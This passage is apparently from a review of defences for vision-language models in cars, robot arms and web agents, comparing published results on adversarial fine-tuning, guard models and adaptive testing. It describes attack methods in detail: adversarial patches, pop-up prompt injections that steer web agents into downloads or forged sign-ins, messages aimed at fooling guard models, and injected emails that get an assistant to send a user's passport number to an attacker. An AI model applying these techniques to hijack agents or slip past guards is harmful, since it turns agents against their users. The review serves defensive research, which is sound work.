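NutVLM's results against other attacks were uneven. On Dolphins, it raised the score under a standard pixel search from 40.3 to 45.9, but lowered it under a simpler one-step attack from 44.4 to 43.2. Three of the six attacks raised the undefended model's score above its level on clean frames, so either those attacks are poor tests of a defence or the score is a poor measure of safe driving.

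The system was also slow, processing 0.44 frames a second with prompt correction and 0.46 without it. The correction adds little delay, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers more than 30 metres between frames either way.

### Driving: training without attack examples

Two approaches from researchers at Clemson University instead change how the model learns. They use ordinary driving data, so they don't need scarce attack examples.

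MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, fine-tuned six general vision-language models on traffic signs, lane centring and vehicle detection. They call the fine-tuned models vehicle vision-language models, or V2LMs. The sign images came from a German collection of photographs, and the other two tasks used a driving simulator. No model recognised more than about 31% of the signs before fine-tuning, but those fine-tuned on signs alone recognised between 88% and 99%.

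The tests used shadows cast on signs, patches that resemble dirty road surfaces and camouflage patterns on vehicles. None of these attacks appeared in training, although the models had trained on similar road scenes. The shadows reduced one conventional sign classifier's accuracy from 94.9% to 55.8% and another's from 96.2% to 23.1%. The six V2LMs trained only on signs lost between 8.6 and 15.8 percentage points.

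According to the abstract, V2LMs lose less than 8% accuracy on average. The published accuracies across all six models and three tasks give an average loss of 8.7 points for models trained on one task each and 8.3 for models trained on all three, so the abstract slightly understates the loss. The discrepancy is larger for NVILA-8B, the best of the six. The introduction gives its accuracy under attack as about 98%, but the detailed results give 86.0% on shadowed signs, or 91.1% when the model was trained on all three tasks.

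The V2LM study also contains a rare direct test of adversarial training in driving. Training on other attacks raised the weaker conventional classifier's accuracy on shadowed signs from 23% to 60%, but reduced its accuracy on clean signs from 96% to 68%. The same kind of training changed the results of two vision-language models, NVILA and Qwen-VL, by at most three points.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues conclude that vision-language models are inherently robust, but they used attacks that earlier work had aimed at conventional networks, and they don't report optimising any of them against a V2LM. Conventional classifiers presumably share more weaknesses with the networks those attacks originally targeted. The V2LMs had also learned from far more images before any driving data, so the comparison can't show whether language, scale or the choice of attack explains the difference in robustness.

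Later work by some of the same researchers makes the claim harder to accept. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) optimised patches against three driving models, including Dolphins, and displayed them on simulated bus shelters and billboards. They then tested each patch on the other two models. The transfer rate, which is a patch's success on another model divided by its success on the model it was made for, ranged from 73% to 91% and averaged roughly 82%. At that average, a patch that worked 90% of the time on its original target might work about 74% of the time on another model.

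Transferred patches also steered the model's output in 65% to 79% of the frames in which the car had to decide what to do, so averaging over several frames might not remove the effect. Using a vision-language model therefore doesn't protect a driving system from patches made for other such models. Fernandez and colleagues did not test V2LMs, which might do better, so a carmaker would want to test them before relying on them.

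The second approach, LAMDA, uses a vision-language model only during training. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, had NVILA describe each sign, for example as a red octagon that means stop. A frozen text encoder turned the descriptions and the signs' names into vectors. A conventional image classifier then trained on

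$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{align}} + \mu L_{\text{name}}$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second moves the image's features towards the description of the correct sign and away from the others. The third teaches the classifier which signs have similar names, so that confusing two speed limits is penalised less than confusing a speed limit with a stop sign. λ and μ weight the two language terms. After training, the developer discards the text vectors and keeps a fast, ordinary classifier. LAMDA therefore doesn't protect a vision-language model, but it suggests how a carmaker might use one.

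The method improved accuracy under shadows, light interference and printed patches for all four classifiers and both sign datasets. On the German signs, accuracy under shadows rose by 3.3 to 12.5 points, and the classifier that gained most went from 61.4% to 73.9%. Text about irrelevant subjects lowered that classifier's accuracy under shadows by 6.4 points, which is good evidence that the descriptions mattered and not just the extra loss terms. Each language term alone added at most 4.9 points, so most of the gain came from using them together.

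With LAMDA, all four classifiers reached 99.99% accuracy on clean German signs, whether they had started at 96.0% or 99.5%. Because these scores are so uniform and nearly perfect, it is worth checking whether the test set may contain near-copies of training images. Doubling both weights left one classifier worse than ordinary training did, and the team identified the best weights using results on the same attacks that they report. They excluded adversarial training because they wanted every method to train on clean data, so the results can't show whether training on attack examples would have helped more.

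In the physical trial, the team stuck printed patches on a speed-limit sign and photographed it from four distances. The classifiers identified the sign correctly in six of 16 combinations of classifier and distance after ordinary training, and in 12 after training with LAMDA. The improvement is encouraging, but the trial tested only one sign and one pair of patches.

Here is how the three driving defences compare.

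| Defence | What it changes | Attack examples in training | Test attack aimed at the defended system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutVLM | The camera image or the prompt | None for the driving model | None reported |
| V2LM | The vision-language model's weights | None | None reported |
| LAMDA | A conventional sign classifier's weights | None | Left to future work |

*NutVLM* calls CADA an adaptive attack because it suits driving systems in general. An attack adapted to NutVLM would have to account for its detector, for instance by keeping the reconstruction errors too small to trigger an alarm. For LAMDA, MohajerAnsari and colleagues made every attack against two fixed classifiers, and they acknowledge that they did not test attacks by someone with access to the deployed one. The driving results could fall sharply under such an attack, as the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' classifier did.

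### Robotics: fine-tuning the encoder against patches

A robot arm can drop an object or hit someone if its model misreads a scene. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) tested adversarial fine-tuning on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model. The attacker places a patch in the camera's view, covering about 5% of the image. Unlike in a pixel perturbation with a small budget, the attacker can change the pixels inside the patch by any amount but can't change the rest of the image.

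The defence trains only the visual encoder φ and keeps a frozen copy of the original, $\phi_{\text{org}}$:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\alpha\,\|\phi(v)-\phi_{\text{org}}(v)\|_2^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|\phi(v\oplus\delta)-\phi_{\text{org}}(v)\|_2^2\Big]$$

Here v is a camera image and $v\oplus\delta$ is the same image with patch δ in it. The first term preserves the encoder's response to clean images, and the second trains it to respond to a patched image as if the patch weren't there. This is close to FARE, but it uses a patch instead of faint noise and adds a separate term for clean images. Xu and colleagues set α to 0.5, which weights the two terms equally.

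At every step, the training program adjusts the patch to disturb the encoder's features, then updates the encoder. Every 1,000 steps, it replaces the patch with a random one so that the encoder doesn't learn to ignore only one pattern. The method needs ordinary robot images but no collected attacks, so it suits a field with few examples of attacks. The developer can put the new encoder back into OpenVLA without retraining the rest of the model.

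Xu and colleagues measured failure rates on four groups of simulated tasks. EDPA is the patch method used in training. UPA and UADA are earlier methods that contributed no training examples. Each cell gives the failure rate before and after fine-tuning.

| Tasks | No patch | EDPA | UPA | UADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1%, then 17.9% | 100%, then 39.4% | 99.1%, then 46.6% | 98.9%, then 65.4% |
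| Object | 12.0%, then 17.3% | 100%, then 58.6% | 92.1%, then 43.9% | 92.5%, then 58.8% |
| Goal | 26.9%, then 22.8% | 100%, then 73.9% | 98.9%, then 68.3% | 98.6%, then 91.6% |
| Long | 48.1%, then 49.0% | 100%, then 91.2% | 99.6%, then 86.7% | 99.6%, then 97.4% |
| Average | 25.3%, then 26.8% | 100%, then 65.8% | 97.4%, then 61.4% | 97.4%, then 78.3% |

Protection carried over to both new methods, and against UPA it was slightly better than against the patches used in training. The fine-tuned model performed only slightly worse when there was no patch. A patch of random noise, which had raised the average failure rate to 46.7%, had almost no effect on the fine-tuned model. But the defended robot still failed most of the time against every optimised patch. On the long tasks it succeeded about 9% of the time with an EDPA patch in view, compared with 51% without one.

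All three methods produce patches of the same size, with shapes that look like a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA's encoder has become too sensitive to robot arms, because one appears in nearly every training image. If they are right, the three methods exploit the same weakness, and training against one would help with the others. The test therefore shows that the training transfers to new methods within one family. A patch with a written instruction on it could still work, since the training patches contain no lettering and the loss doesn't train the encoder to ignore it.

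The robot results also depend on whether Xu and colleagues recomputed the patches for the fine-tuned encoder, which they don't state in their main description of the experiment. FARE looked undamaged until Schlarmann and colleagues recomputed the attack images for it, so if the robot tests reused old patches, recomputing them would probably raise the failure rates again.

Choosing a different model may help more than fine-tuning OpenVLA. π0, another vision-language-action model, failed 46% of the time under EDPA with no defence, compared with 66% for the fine-tuned OpenVLA. π0 also gets a second view from a camera on the robot's wrist. Xu and colleagues put a separate patch in each camera's view because they couldn't make one patch appear correctly in both, so the attack may have been weaker than a real one. The models differ in other ways too, but a developer could reasonably try adding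 a second camera before retraining an encoder.

### Robotics: protection beyond the camera

A robot can also fail because someone phrases an instruction oddly, an object gets in the way or a motor moves slightly too far. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested models against 17 such disturbances to the robot's observations, instructions, environment and actions. Most were random noise or everyday variation, so the tests measure reliability more than resistance to an attacker.

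One of the systems, BYOVLA, finds distracting parts of the camera image and paints over them while the robot works. It improved success by 22.3 points when the image had dead pixels, but by only 4.0 points on average across the visual disturbances. It did not improve success on the other three groups.

Guo and colleagues conclude that visual robustness doesn't extend to other kinds of disturbance. This is plausible but not very surprising for BYOVLA, which changes only the image and can't correct a motor error. BYOVLA also involves no adversarial fine-tuning, so the result doesn't directly test a hardened encoder like Xu and colleagues'. But such an encoder would probably have the same limitation, because it also changes only what the rest of the model receives from the camera.

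The models were most sensitive to errors in their own actions. Noise equal to 2.5% of the allowed range cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and 5% made it fail completely. The model had learned from recordings of successful movements, so one wrong movement puts the arm in a position that was not in the recordings, which makes the next movement more likely to be wrong.

RobustVLA fine-tunes the model to withstand both errors in its actions and disturbances in its inputs. For actions, it searches for the small error that most increases the training loss, then trains the model on the altered action alongside the correct one. For inputs, it trains the model to choose the same action when a disturbance changes the image or the wording but not the task.

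Because there are so many possible disturbances, the program also has to choose which to practise. It estimates how much harm each one does, adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried, and picks the one with the highest total. Training therefore concentrates on the model's worst weaknesses but still occasionally checks the others. A developer with only a few examples of several attack families could use the same rule to decide which family to train on next, although the rule can only choose from disturbances already on the list.

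Averaged over all 17 disturbances, the success rate rose by 12.6 points with π0 and 10.4 points with OpenVLA. On a real robot arm, with only 25 training demonstrations, RobustVLA's success rate under four kinds of disturbance was 65.6 points higher than π0's. With 100 demonstrations, the gap was 30 points. These were demonstrations of the task, not of attacks, so the result suggests that this kind of training helps most when a developer has little data of any sort. The result doesn't show how well the training works against disturbances left out of it.

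Making a robot give the same response to every variation can also remove information it needs. In one set of experiments, a robot's model trained on images with widely varied colours resisted a spotlight attack in simulation. But on real tasks that depended on colour, its success rate was at most 48.8%, compared with 78.8% for the undefended model.

The broader training failed because it treated every recoloured image as the same scene. This taught the model that red and blue are interchangeable, which is a problem when the task is to pick up the red cup and leave the blue one. When the researchers kept hue fixed during training, the model succeeded on 95.0% of the real tasks, and on 88.8% under attack. This narrower training did better on clean scenes than no defence. The broader version's failure had not shown up in simulation.

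A hospital could make the same mistake with tissue slides, where stain colour helps distinguish cell types. Training on randomly recoloured slides might make a model more reliable under unusual lighting but worse at finding tumours. The hospital could catch this by testing the defended model on slides from its own microscopes where the diagnosis depends on colour.

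## Web agents tested by attackers who know the defence

A web agent carries out tasks in a browser by clicking and typing. Attack examples are much easier to produce for a web agent than for a medical scanner or a car, because a program can write a web page, add an instruction meant to divert the agent, and run the agent on it as often as the developer likes. Adding such an instruction to the page is called visual prompt injection. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark for these attacks that covers five domains, including web automation.

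A program can also check the outcome of an attack. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) served attack pages locally for a benchmark called AdaptiveVPI. They logged the addresses the agent visited, the actions it took and the requests it sent, including any request for the attacker's file. Scoring 180 runs took about 0.2 seconds and needed neither a list of refusal phrases nor a second model as judge. The check is a little crude, because it counts any text the agent types on a forged sign-in page as a success for the attacker, whether or not the text is a real password.

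### Generated pages and real ones

Easily produced examples are useful only if they resemble what a real attacker would put on a real page. *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains a defence of the same name entirely on synthetic pages, because real pages are hard to obtain and control in large numbers. GPT-5 wrote 20 pages on each of 164 topics, in 230 design styles. Chen and colleagues then inserted instructions from Stanford Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary tasks for training assistants, at random places in these pages. An everyday writing task is out of place on a shop's page, but an attacker trying to steal something would give different instructions.

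A later defence, *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), trains on a mixture of data from two sources. The researchers sent an agent to popular websites, saved what it saw and added attacks as pop-ups, banners and similar elements. They also built imitation email, messaging, shopping and social media platforms, where the attacks appear inside messages and comments. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the attacks for both. The table gives the percentage of attacks that WARD's smaller version detected after training on each source. The last four columns show results on benchmarks that contributed no training examples.

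| Training pages | WARD's own test | Popup | EIA | VPI-Bench | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation platforms | 95.3 | 81.2 | 87.8 | 99.4 | 100 |
| Real websites | 86.4 | 100 | 100 | 76.5 | 100 |
| Both | 98.8 | 99.7 | 100 | 98.7 | 100 |

Training on real pages did not consistently produce a better guard than training on imitations. The guard trained on real websites missed nearly a quarter of the VPI-Bench attacks, and the guard trained on imitations missed nearly a fifth of the Popup attacks. The attack's position on the page probably mattered more than whether the page was real, though the two training sources differ in both respects. Researchers also devised the attacks in all four outside benchmarks, so these benchmarks don't make up for the lack of records of real attacks.

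### WebAgentGuard

WebAgentGuard is a separate vision-language model that runs beside the agent. It receives the user's instruction, the screenshot and the page's text, and decides whether the agent's next action may go ahead. If it flags the action, the user has to approve it or the task ends.

Chen and colleagues trained the model in two steps. They began with supervised training on 1,921 pages, about half of them with an injected instruction, each paired with reasoning written by GPT-5 and the correct verdict. They then used reinforcement learning on 3,454 more pages. In this step, the model writes five answers about a page, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it has the required format and the correct verdict, and 0 otherwise. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more probable, so the model learns nothing from a page when all five get the same reward. When Chen and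 colleagues skipped the first step for the 8-billion-parameter version, it couldn't reliably produce the required format, so all its answers got 0 and it didn't improve.

The supervised step produced most of the improvement. On VPI-Bench, it raised the share of attacks that the 8-billion-parameter version detected from 42.2% to 84.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 87.6%. For the 4-billion version, the share rose from 40.5% to 85.0% and then to 86.0%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 306 pages, which would mean that reinforcement learning caught about ten more attacks with the larger version and three more with the smaller one. Fewer than 2,000 artificial pages were enough for a large improvement, which is encouraging for developers with little data.

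The larger guard detected 98.4% of the attacks on Chen and colleagues' own test pages, but 93.7% on outside pages from EIA and 90.2% on those from Popup. Chen and colleagues then connected it to two working agents on copies of Amazon, Booking and BBC pages, where it cut attack success to between 0 and 1.7%. When Cao and colleagues repeated this test with messaging and email added, attacks on one of the agents succeeded 13.3% of the time in messaging and 11.7% in email. They also found that the guard raised false alarms on about 12% to 14% of the steps in harmless tasks.

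Chen and colleagues tested an attack that addresses the guard directly with a single fixed instruction, which raised detection on VPI-Bench to 100%. Cao and colleagues put a less obvious message in the page's text, and the larger guard's detection rate on EIA fell from 84.7% to 26.8%, so Chen and colleagues' result was due more to the message than to the guard.

The two teams overlap considerably, and *WARD* has the same lead author as VPI-Bench. These ties mean the teams should know where the older guard is weak, but they also make VPI-Bench less independent than the other three benchmarks.

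### WARD

Cao and colleagues built the guard model WARD to raise fewer false alarms and to resist attacks on WARD itself. They trained versions with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters in three stages.

The first stage used 177,585 samples, a little over half of them harmless. Many harmless samples contain an ordinary notice in the same kind of place as an attack, so the guard can't succeed by flagging every pop-up. It is trained to output its reasoning, a verdict, the attack's location and the attacker's aim. Five of the six types of attack draw on only 100 aims each, so the samples are less varied than their number suggests.

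The second stage used 10,500 attacks that also carried a message addressed to the guard, and an equal number of harmless samples. Before this stage, such a message could reduce the larger version's detection rate on VPI-Bench to 17.3%. Afterwards, both versions detected every attack, even though the test messages differed from those used in training.

In the third stage, the attacker, Gemini 3 Flash, adapts to the current guard. It gets up to five tries to write an attack that the guard will miss, and can see the guard's reasoning and a record of what has failed. Another check discards candidates that are implausible or not recognisably malicious. The guard then trains on the attacks that got past it. It earns a full reward for identifying both the correct verdict and location, and half the reward for the correct verdict alone. Cao and colleagues ran this cycle three times.

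The finished guards detected every attack in Popup, EIA, VPI-Bench and WASP, and raised false alarms on less than 0.4% of the steps in harmless tasks. Against an attacker with ten tries, the third stage reduced the smaller guard's failure rate from 28.75% to about 5.6%. But only the websites in this test were new, because the attacker was the same model and worked in the same way as in training.

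In a second adaptive test, GPT-5.1 wrote the attacks, using a different search method, for text tasks such as summarising reports and answering questions. Across 1,700 cases, about 3% of attacks succeeded against WARD, compared with 92% against each of two other detectors. That is impressive transfer to a new domain and a new attacker. But the comparison counts only attack success, so it doesn't measure how often WARD would flag harmless text of this kind. The test also included no screenshots, and Cao and colleagues warn that WARD may not stop pixel perturbations that contain no readable instruction.

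### AdvSim2Real

Both guards leave the agent unchanged. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained the agent itself, together with a model that writes tasks and a model that attacks. All three start from the same 4-billion-parameter model and work in a simulated web, where a fourth model predicts, as text, the page that would follow each click. A fifth model judges whether the agent completed the user's task. The simulator and judge weights stay fixed.

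The first stage contains no attacks. The task writer proposes tasks such as filling in a form from records on the page, and the agent tries each one several times. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its tries, the task writer earns

$$q(p) = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for repeating itself. A task that the agent completes in four tries out of eight earns 1, and one it completes in six earns 0.5. A task it always completes earns nothing, because, as with WebAgentGuard's five answers, there would be no difference between the tries to learn from.

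In the second stage, the program saves attack-free runs, replays each up to a chosen step, inserts an instruction from the attacker and lets the agent continue. The attacker earns a reward only for turning a success into a failure. If the agent completes a task in six of eight clean runs but fails in three of those six once the instruction is added, the attacker earns 3/6, or 0.5, again minus a penalty for repetition. The agent then trains on clean tasks, new attacks and attacks from earlier rounds, which should make it less likely to lose its resistance to the old ones.

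Hashmi and colleagues tested the agent on 150 tasks. Without attacks, the share of tasks the judge marked complete rose from 74.9% before training to 81.3% after. Under the attackers used in training, it rose from 48.1% to 57.5%. They also tested the agent against Kimi-K3, a much more capable model that was not used in training. Kimi-K3 monitored each run and could choose when to insert a single instruction. Under its attacks, the original agent completed 23.00% of tasks and the trained agent completed 30.72%.

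These figures measure how often the agent completed the user's task, not how often attacks succeeded, so higher is better. An agent can fail the task under attack without doing what the attacker asked, for example by using up its 12 allowed actions. The original agent ended 28.3% of its runs under Kimi-K3 without a final answer, compared with about 14% to 15% for the trained versions, so part of the gain came from finishing more often.

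The improvement is 7.72 percentage points, or 33.6% relative to the starting figure. Each version had about 300 runs, so if the runs are independent, the true gain is plausibly between about 1 and 15 points. The trained agent was also better at the tasks in general, but that doesn't explain the whole gain. Under attack from Kimi-K3, the original agent completed 31% as many tasks as it did without an attack, while the trained agent completed 38% as many.

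It is less clear that training on attacks was responsible. Against the attackers used in training, the first stage alone raised completion from 48.1% to 54.3%, before the agent had seen an attack. Hashmi and colleagues did not test that version against Kimi-K3. When they trained the agent only on attacks, completion reached 57.0%, almost as high as with both stages. Either stage alone seems to provide much of the benefit.

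The simulator is a bigger concern, because Hashmi and colleagues measured resistance to attacks only there, and it sometimes displays values the agent never entered. The ability to do tasks did carry over to a real browser, where the first stage raised the share of forms submitted correctly from 25.6% to 44.4% with no attacks. The researchers also didn't check that each task was still possible after an attack had changed the page. The agent reads pages as text, so a hospital whose agent works from screenshots would have to test visual attacks separately.

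### The case for adaptive testing

Kimi-K3 reacts to what the agent does, but it gets only one instruction per run and doesn't revise it after a failure, though a determined attacker would. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that a defence should be judged by how it performs against the strongest attacker, who knows how it works and has plenty of computing power. Computer security research usually assumes such an attacker. The paper doesn't count a defence as secure if a day's work on rented GPUs defeats it.

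They applied this standard to 12 defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. They attacked each one with a method likely to work, choosing among gradient search, reinforcement learning, trial-and-error search by a language model, and a competition with over 500 human participants. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the 12. Two defences that mark or repeat parts of the prompt had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but they let through more than 95% of the attacks adapted to them.

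Nasr and colleagues found none of the 12 defences robust, including the three that trained the model on attack examples in the hope that it would also resist new ones. These results all concern text, so they are a reason to expect trouble with images and screenshots, but they don't measure how much.

### AdaptiveVPI

Zhang and colleagues applied this kind of test to web agents that use screenshots. They laid six ordinary-looking pop-ups over screenshots of ten real websites and gave each pop-up three possible harmful outcomes: downloading a file, typing into a forged sign-in page or granting a permission. This makes 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent, or 360 in all. One kind sees only screenshots, while the other also gets a list of the page's buttons and other elements. The screenshot does not show where the pop-up's button really leads. An attack counts as a compromise only if the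 agent carries out the harmful action before the defence intervenes.

In the adaptive test, a language model received a description of the defence but had no access to its weights. It had up to ten rounds to revise the pop-up's wording and the page's appearance, and received the defence's response after each round. The harmful outcome stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues then tested the resulting page in three new runs.

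The table gives compromise rates on the fixed pages, then on the revised ones. The averages for fixed pages are calculated from the published rates. ICD puts examples of cautious behaviour in the agent's prompt. DeAction checks each proposed action against the user's task, and SnapGuard checks the screenshot for suspicious features.

| Defence | Screenshot-only agent | Agent that also reads page structure |
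|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% fixed | 89.3% fixed |
| WARD, larger version | 91.5%, then 96.1% | 87.0%, then 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | 24.3%, then 78.3% | 15.9%, then 80.6% |
| DeAction | 60.9%, then 88.3% | 70.4%, then 74.1% |
| ICD | 36.9%, then 69.8% | 90.9%, then 95.2% |
| Warning from an earlier benchmark, WASP | 97.2%, then 98.7% | 93.7%, then 97.4% |
| Average of all defences (10 and 11) | 78.2%, then 91.87% | 81.4%, then 91.99% |

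Adaptation explains only a small part of the alarming averages of about 92%. Most of the defences had already failed on the fixed pages, before any adaptation. Adaptation added 14 points to one average and 11 to the other, and most of that increase came from SnapGuard, DeAction and ICD.

Some of the increase may not reflect evasion either. Three detectors never raised an alarm on the fixed pages, so the attacker had nothing to evade, yet the compromise rate for the agent that reads page structure rose by about five or six points. The revised pop-ups were probably more persuasive. The main results don't include a test of an undefended agent on the revised pages, which would have separated the two effects.

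Adaptive testing clearly changed the conclusion about SnapGuard. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on how visually complex the screenshot was, and the fixed pages happened to trigger it. A developer who had tested only on those pages would have credited SnapGuard with recognising attacks. DeAction gave protection, but it raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the agent that reads page structure, compared with only 5 of 60 with the other agent.

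### Why WARD failed on the fixed pages

WARD's result is the most informative for adversarial fine-tuning because Cao and colleagues had trained it on attacks that adapted to it. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that WARD blocked every compromise on VPI-Bench's pop-ups, which openly state what the attacker wants. The larger version of WARD blocked almost no compromises on Zhang and colleagues' own pop-ups, even when these were unrevised. In the terms used for the hospital's X-ray model, these pop-ups are only a new method within the same attack family.

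The training data probably explain much of this. WARD was trained on thousands of ordinary notices labelled harmless, and AdaptiveVPI's pop-ups look like them. The check in WARD's third stage discarded attacks that weren't recognisably malicious, so the attacker in training may never have developed this approach. WARD also receives a page's text and element names, but presumably not the address behind a button. If a forged notice and a genuine one look the same in everything WARD receives, more examples can't teach it to tell them apart.

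When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the larger WARD on examples of their attack pages, the compromise rate fell to zero for both kinds of agent. False alarms on harmless versions of the same pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screenshot-only agent and to 76.7% for the other. On harmless pop-ups from VPI-Bench, they rose from zero to more than 40%. The guard seems to have learned mainly to flag pop-ups. The zero compromise rate is also weak evidence of protection, because Zhang and colleagues describe no held-out attack pages and report no revised attacks on the retrained guard. Checking where a button leads before the agent clicks it might work better than either version of WARD.

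### Attackers with less feedback

One objection to adaptive tests is that some real attackers learn much less from each attempt than the attackers in these tests. Someone who plants a notice on a shopping site may see from the site's records that an agent clicked, but won't normally see a guard's written explanation. The company running the agent can also limit repeated attempts. A defence that fails after ten rounds of detailed feedback might still work reasonably well in use.

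This argument is fair for SnapGuard, and for ICD with the screenshot-only agent, where feedback made a large difference. It doesn't apply to WARD or the warning prompts, which failed against pages whose author had received no feedback.

Attackers can also succeed without access to the agent they target. Zhang and colleagues took revised pages that had worked on their original agent, Qwen3-VL-8B, and showed them unchanged to agents based on two other models. Average compromise rates were between 83.9% and 94.7%. The selection of pages was favourable, since each had succeeded in at least two of three runs on the original agent. The defence was also the one the attacker had studied, so the test does not show how well pages developed against one defence would work against another.

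### Which parts had trained on attacks

WARD is the only defence in AdaptiveVPI that is known to have been trained against an adaptive attacker. Two simpler detectors are classifiers, presumably trained on labelled attacks. The prompt-based defences involve no training, and Zhang and colleagues replaced DeAction's original guard with a general-purpose model.

They did not adversarially fine-tune any of the agents. The companies that made the underlying models may have trained them on such attacks, and Chen and colleagues list Anthropic's computer-use agent among those trained this way. When the agents had no added defence, attacks on three websites succeeded 17% to 37% of the time against Anthropic's agent and 84% to 97% of the time against one using Gemini, but the two agents differ in much more than training.

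The 92% averages therefore apply to guards, prompts and checks placed around an agent. An agent fine-tuned against visual injection might do better, because it could learn to continue with the user's task instead of deciding whether each notice is genuine. AdvSim2Real's agent was trained this way, but only on text. Hashmi and colleagues also mention DMAST, which trains a multimodal web agent and an attacker together, but AdaptiveVPI did not test it.

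## Developers' reports from deployed systems

Unlike most hospitals and university groups, companies that sell web agents control their models' weights, can generate thousands of attacks and can retrain a model when an attack succeeds. AdaptiveVPI tested guards and prompts placed around agents, so the main evidence on commercial agents fine-tuned against injection comes from the companies' own reports. Most of these reports concern indirect prompt injection, which includes visual prompt injection as well as instructions in emails and files that the agent reads as text.

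### Training Gemini on generated attacks

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account. In a typical test, a user has mentioned a passport number earlier in a conversation and now asks Google's Gemini to summarise the latest email. The email comes from an attacker and instructs Gemini to send the number to the attacker's address. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the email function with the right address and number. The attacker knows neither the number nor the conversation, so the same text has to work in many conversations.

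Three automated searches produced the attacks. TAP and Actor-Critic use a language model to write and revise readable sentences, while Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request. An effective attack on Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to produce. A fourth program used successful attacks as examples to generate many thousands more for training.

The training also needed a good response to each attack. Shi and colleagues added a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information, and kept the responses in which Gemini carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker's. They then paired each attack with its response, apparently leaving the warning out, so that the model would learn to behave as if the warning were there. Gemini 2.5 learned from these pairs through supervised fine-tuning, and from further attacks through reinforcement learning. The training data included attacks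 that exploit the email function but none that exploit the calendar function.

The table gives attack success for Gemini 2.0, then for Gemini 2.5, with no other safeguards on.

| Search | Email function, used in training | Calendar function, left out |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8%, then 53.6% | 100%, then 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2%, then 40.8% | 96.8%, then 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8%, then 4.2% | 98.6%, then 0% |

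Each figure is for the best attack that the search found. Against Gemini 2.5, the successful searches took between about 1,600 and 12,500 queries.

Shi and colleagues report that attack success fell by an average of about 47%. They must mean percentage points, because the average fell from 89.4% to 42.1%, a relative reduction of 53%. Success on the calendar function also fell by 47 points, but Beam Search accounts for 70% of that drop, so the figure doesn't establish full transfer to a new tool. Success with readable attacks fell by an average of 36 points on email and only 21 on the calendar.

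Beam Search's zero success rate may also be misleading. When Shi and colleagues tested other defences on Gemini 2.0, attacks computed on the defended model sometimes did worse than attacks computed on the undefended model and then reused. They suspect that some defences give the attack's search poor feedback without removing the weakness. The same could have happened with Beam Search here.

The training looked much more effective in a test with fixed attacks. Shi and colleagues took 1,799 prompts with attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, using five tools absent from the fine-tuning data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. They write that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the model's robustness. Even the adaptive tests used the same three searches that had helped generate the training data, so the calendar attacks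 covered a new domain but did not introduce a new method or family of attack.

A warning in the prompt worked far better than fine-tuning against TAP, the most successful attack. On the calendar function, TAP's success rate was 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 with the warning and 94.6% against the fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 without it. The lowest rate was 6.2%, for Gemini 2.5 with the warning. But the warning also forbids actions a user may want, such as sending a passport number to an airline. Shi and colleagues also think it may work less well against more complicated attacks.

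Google changed much more than the attack training between the two versions, so the table can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues think that Gemini 2.5's greater capability partly explains why readable attacks still worked so often. If they are right, the training may have helped more than it appears to in the table. They cite the model's high score on a public chatbot leaderboard as evidence that it stayed useful, but a model could score well there and still refuse too many legitimate requests that arrive by email.

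### Attackers that improve with the model

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company repeatedly retrains the web agent built into its Atlas browser, which is already in use. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. The attacker can try an injection in a simulator, examine the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the injection several times. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that succeed. Rapid Response also turned observed attacks into training data, but used the data to train a separate guard.

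In one example, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email got the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not, and that all Atlas users have received a retrained agent.

OpenAI does not report the attack success rate before or after the update, how many attempts it allowed, which safeguards were on, or whether the attacks reached the agent through screenshots or text. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks. The retrained agent flagged an injection that had worked before, but this is weak evidence that it would catch new attacks, because that injection had prompted the retraining.

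OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and completing their original task, which discourages over-refusal. In a test on scenarios new to GPT-Red, it successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human testers. After practising on a simulated copy, GPT-Red also got a working vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50.

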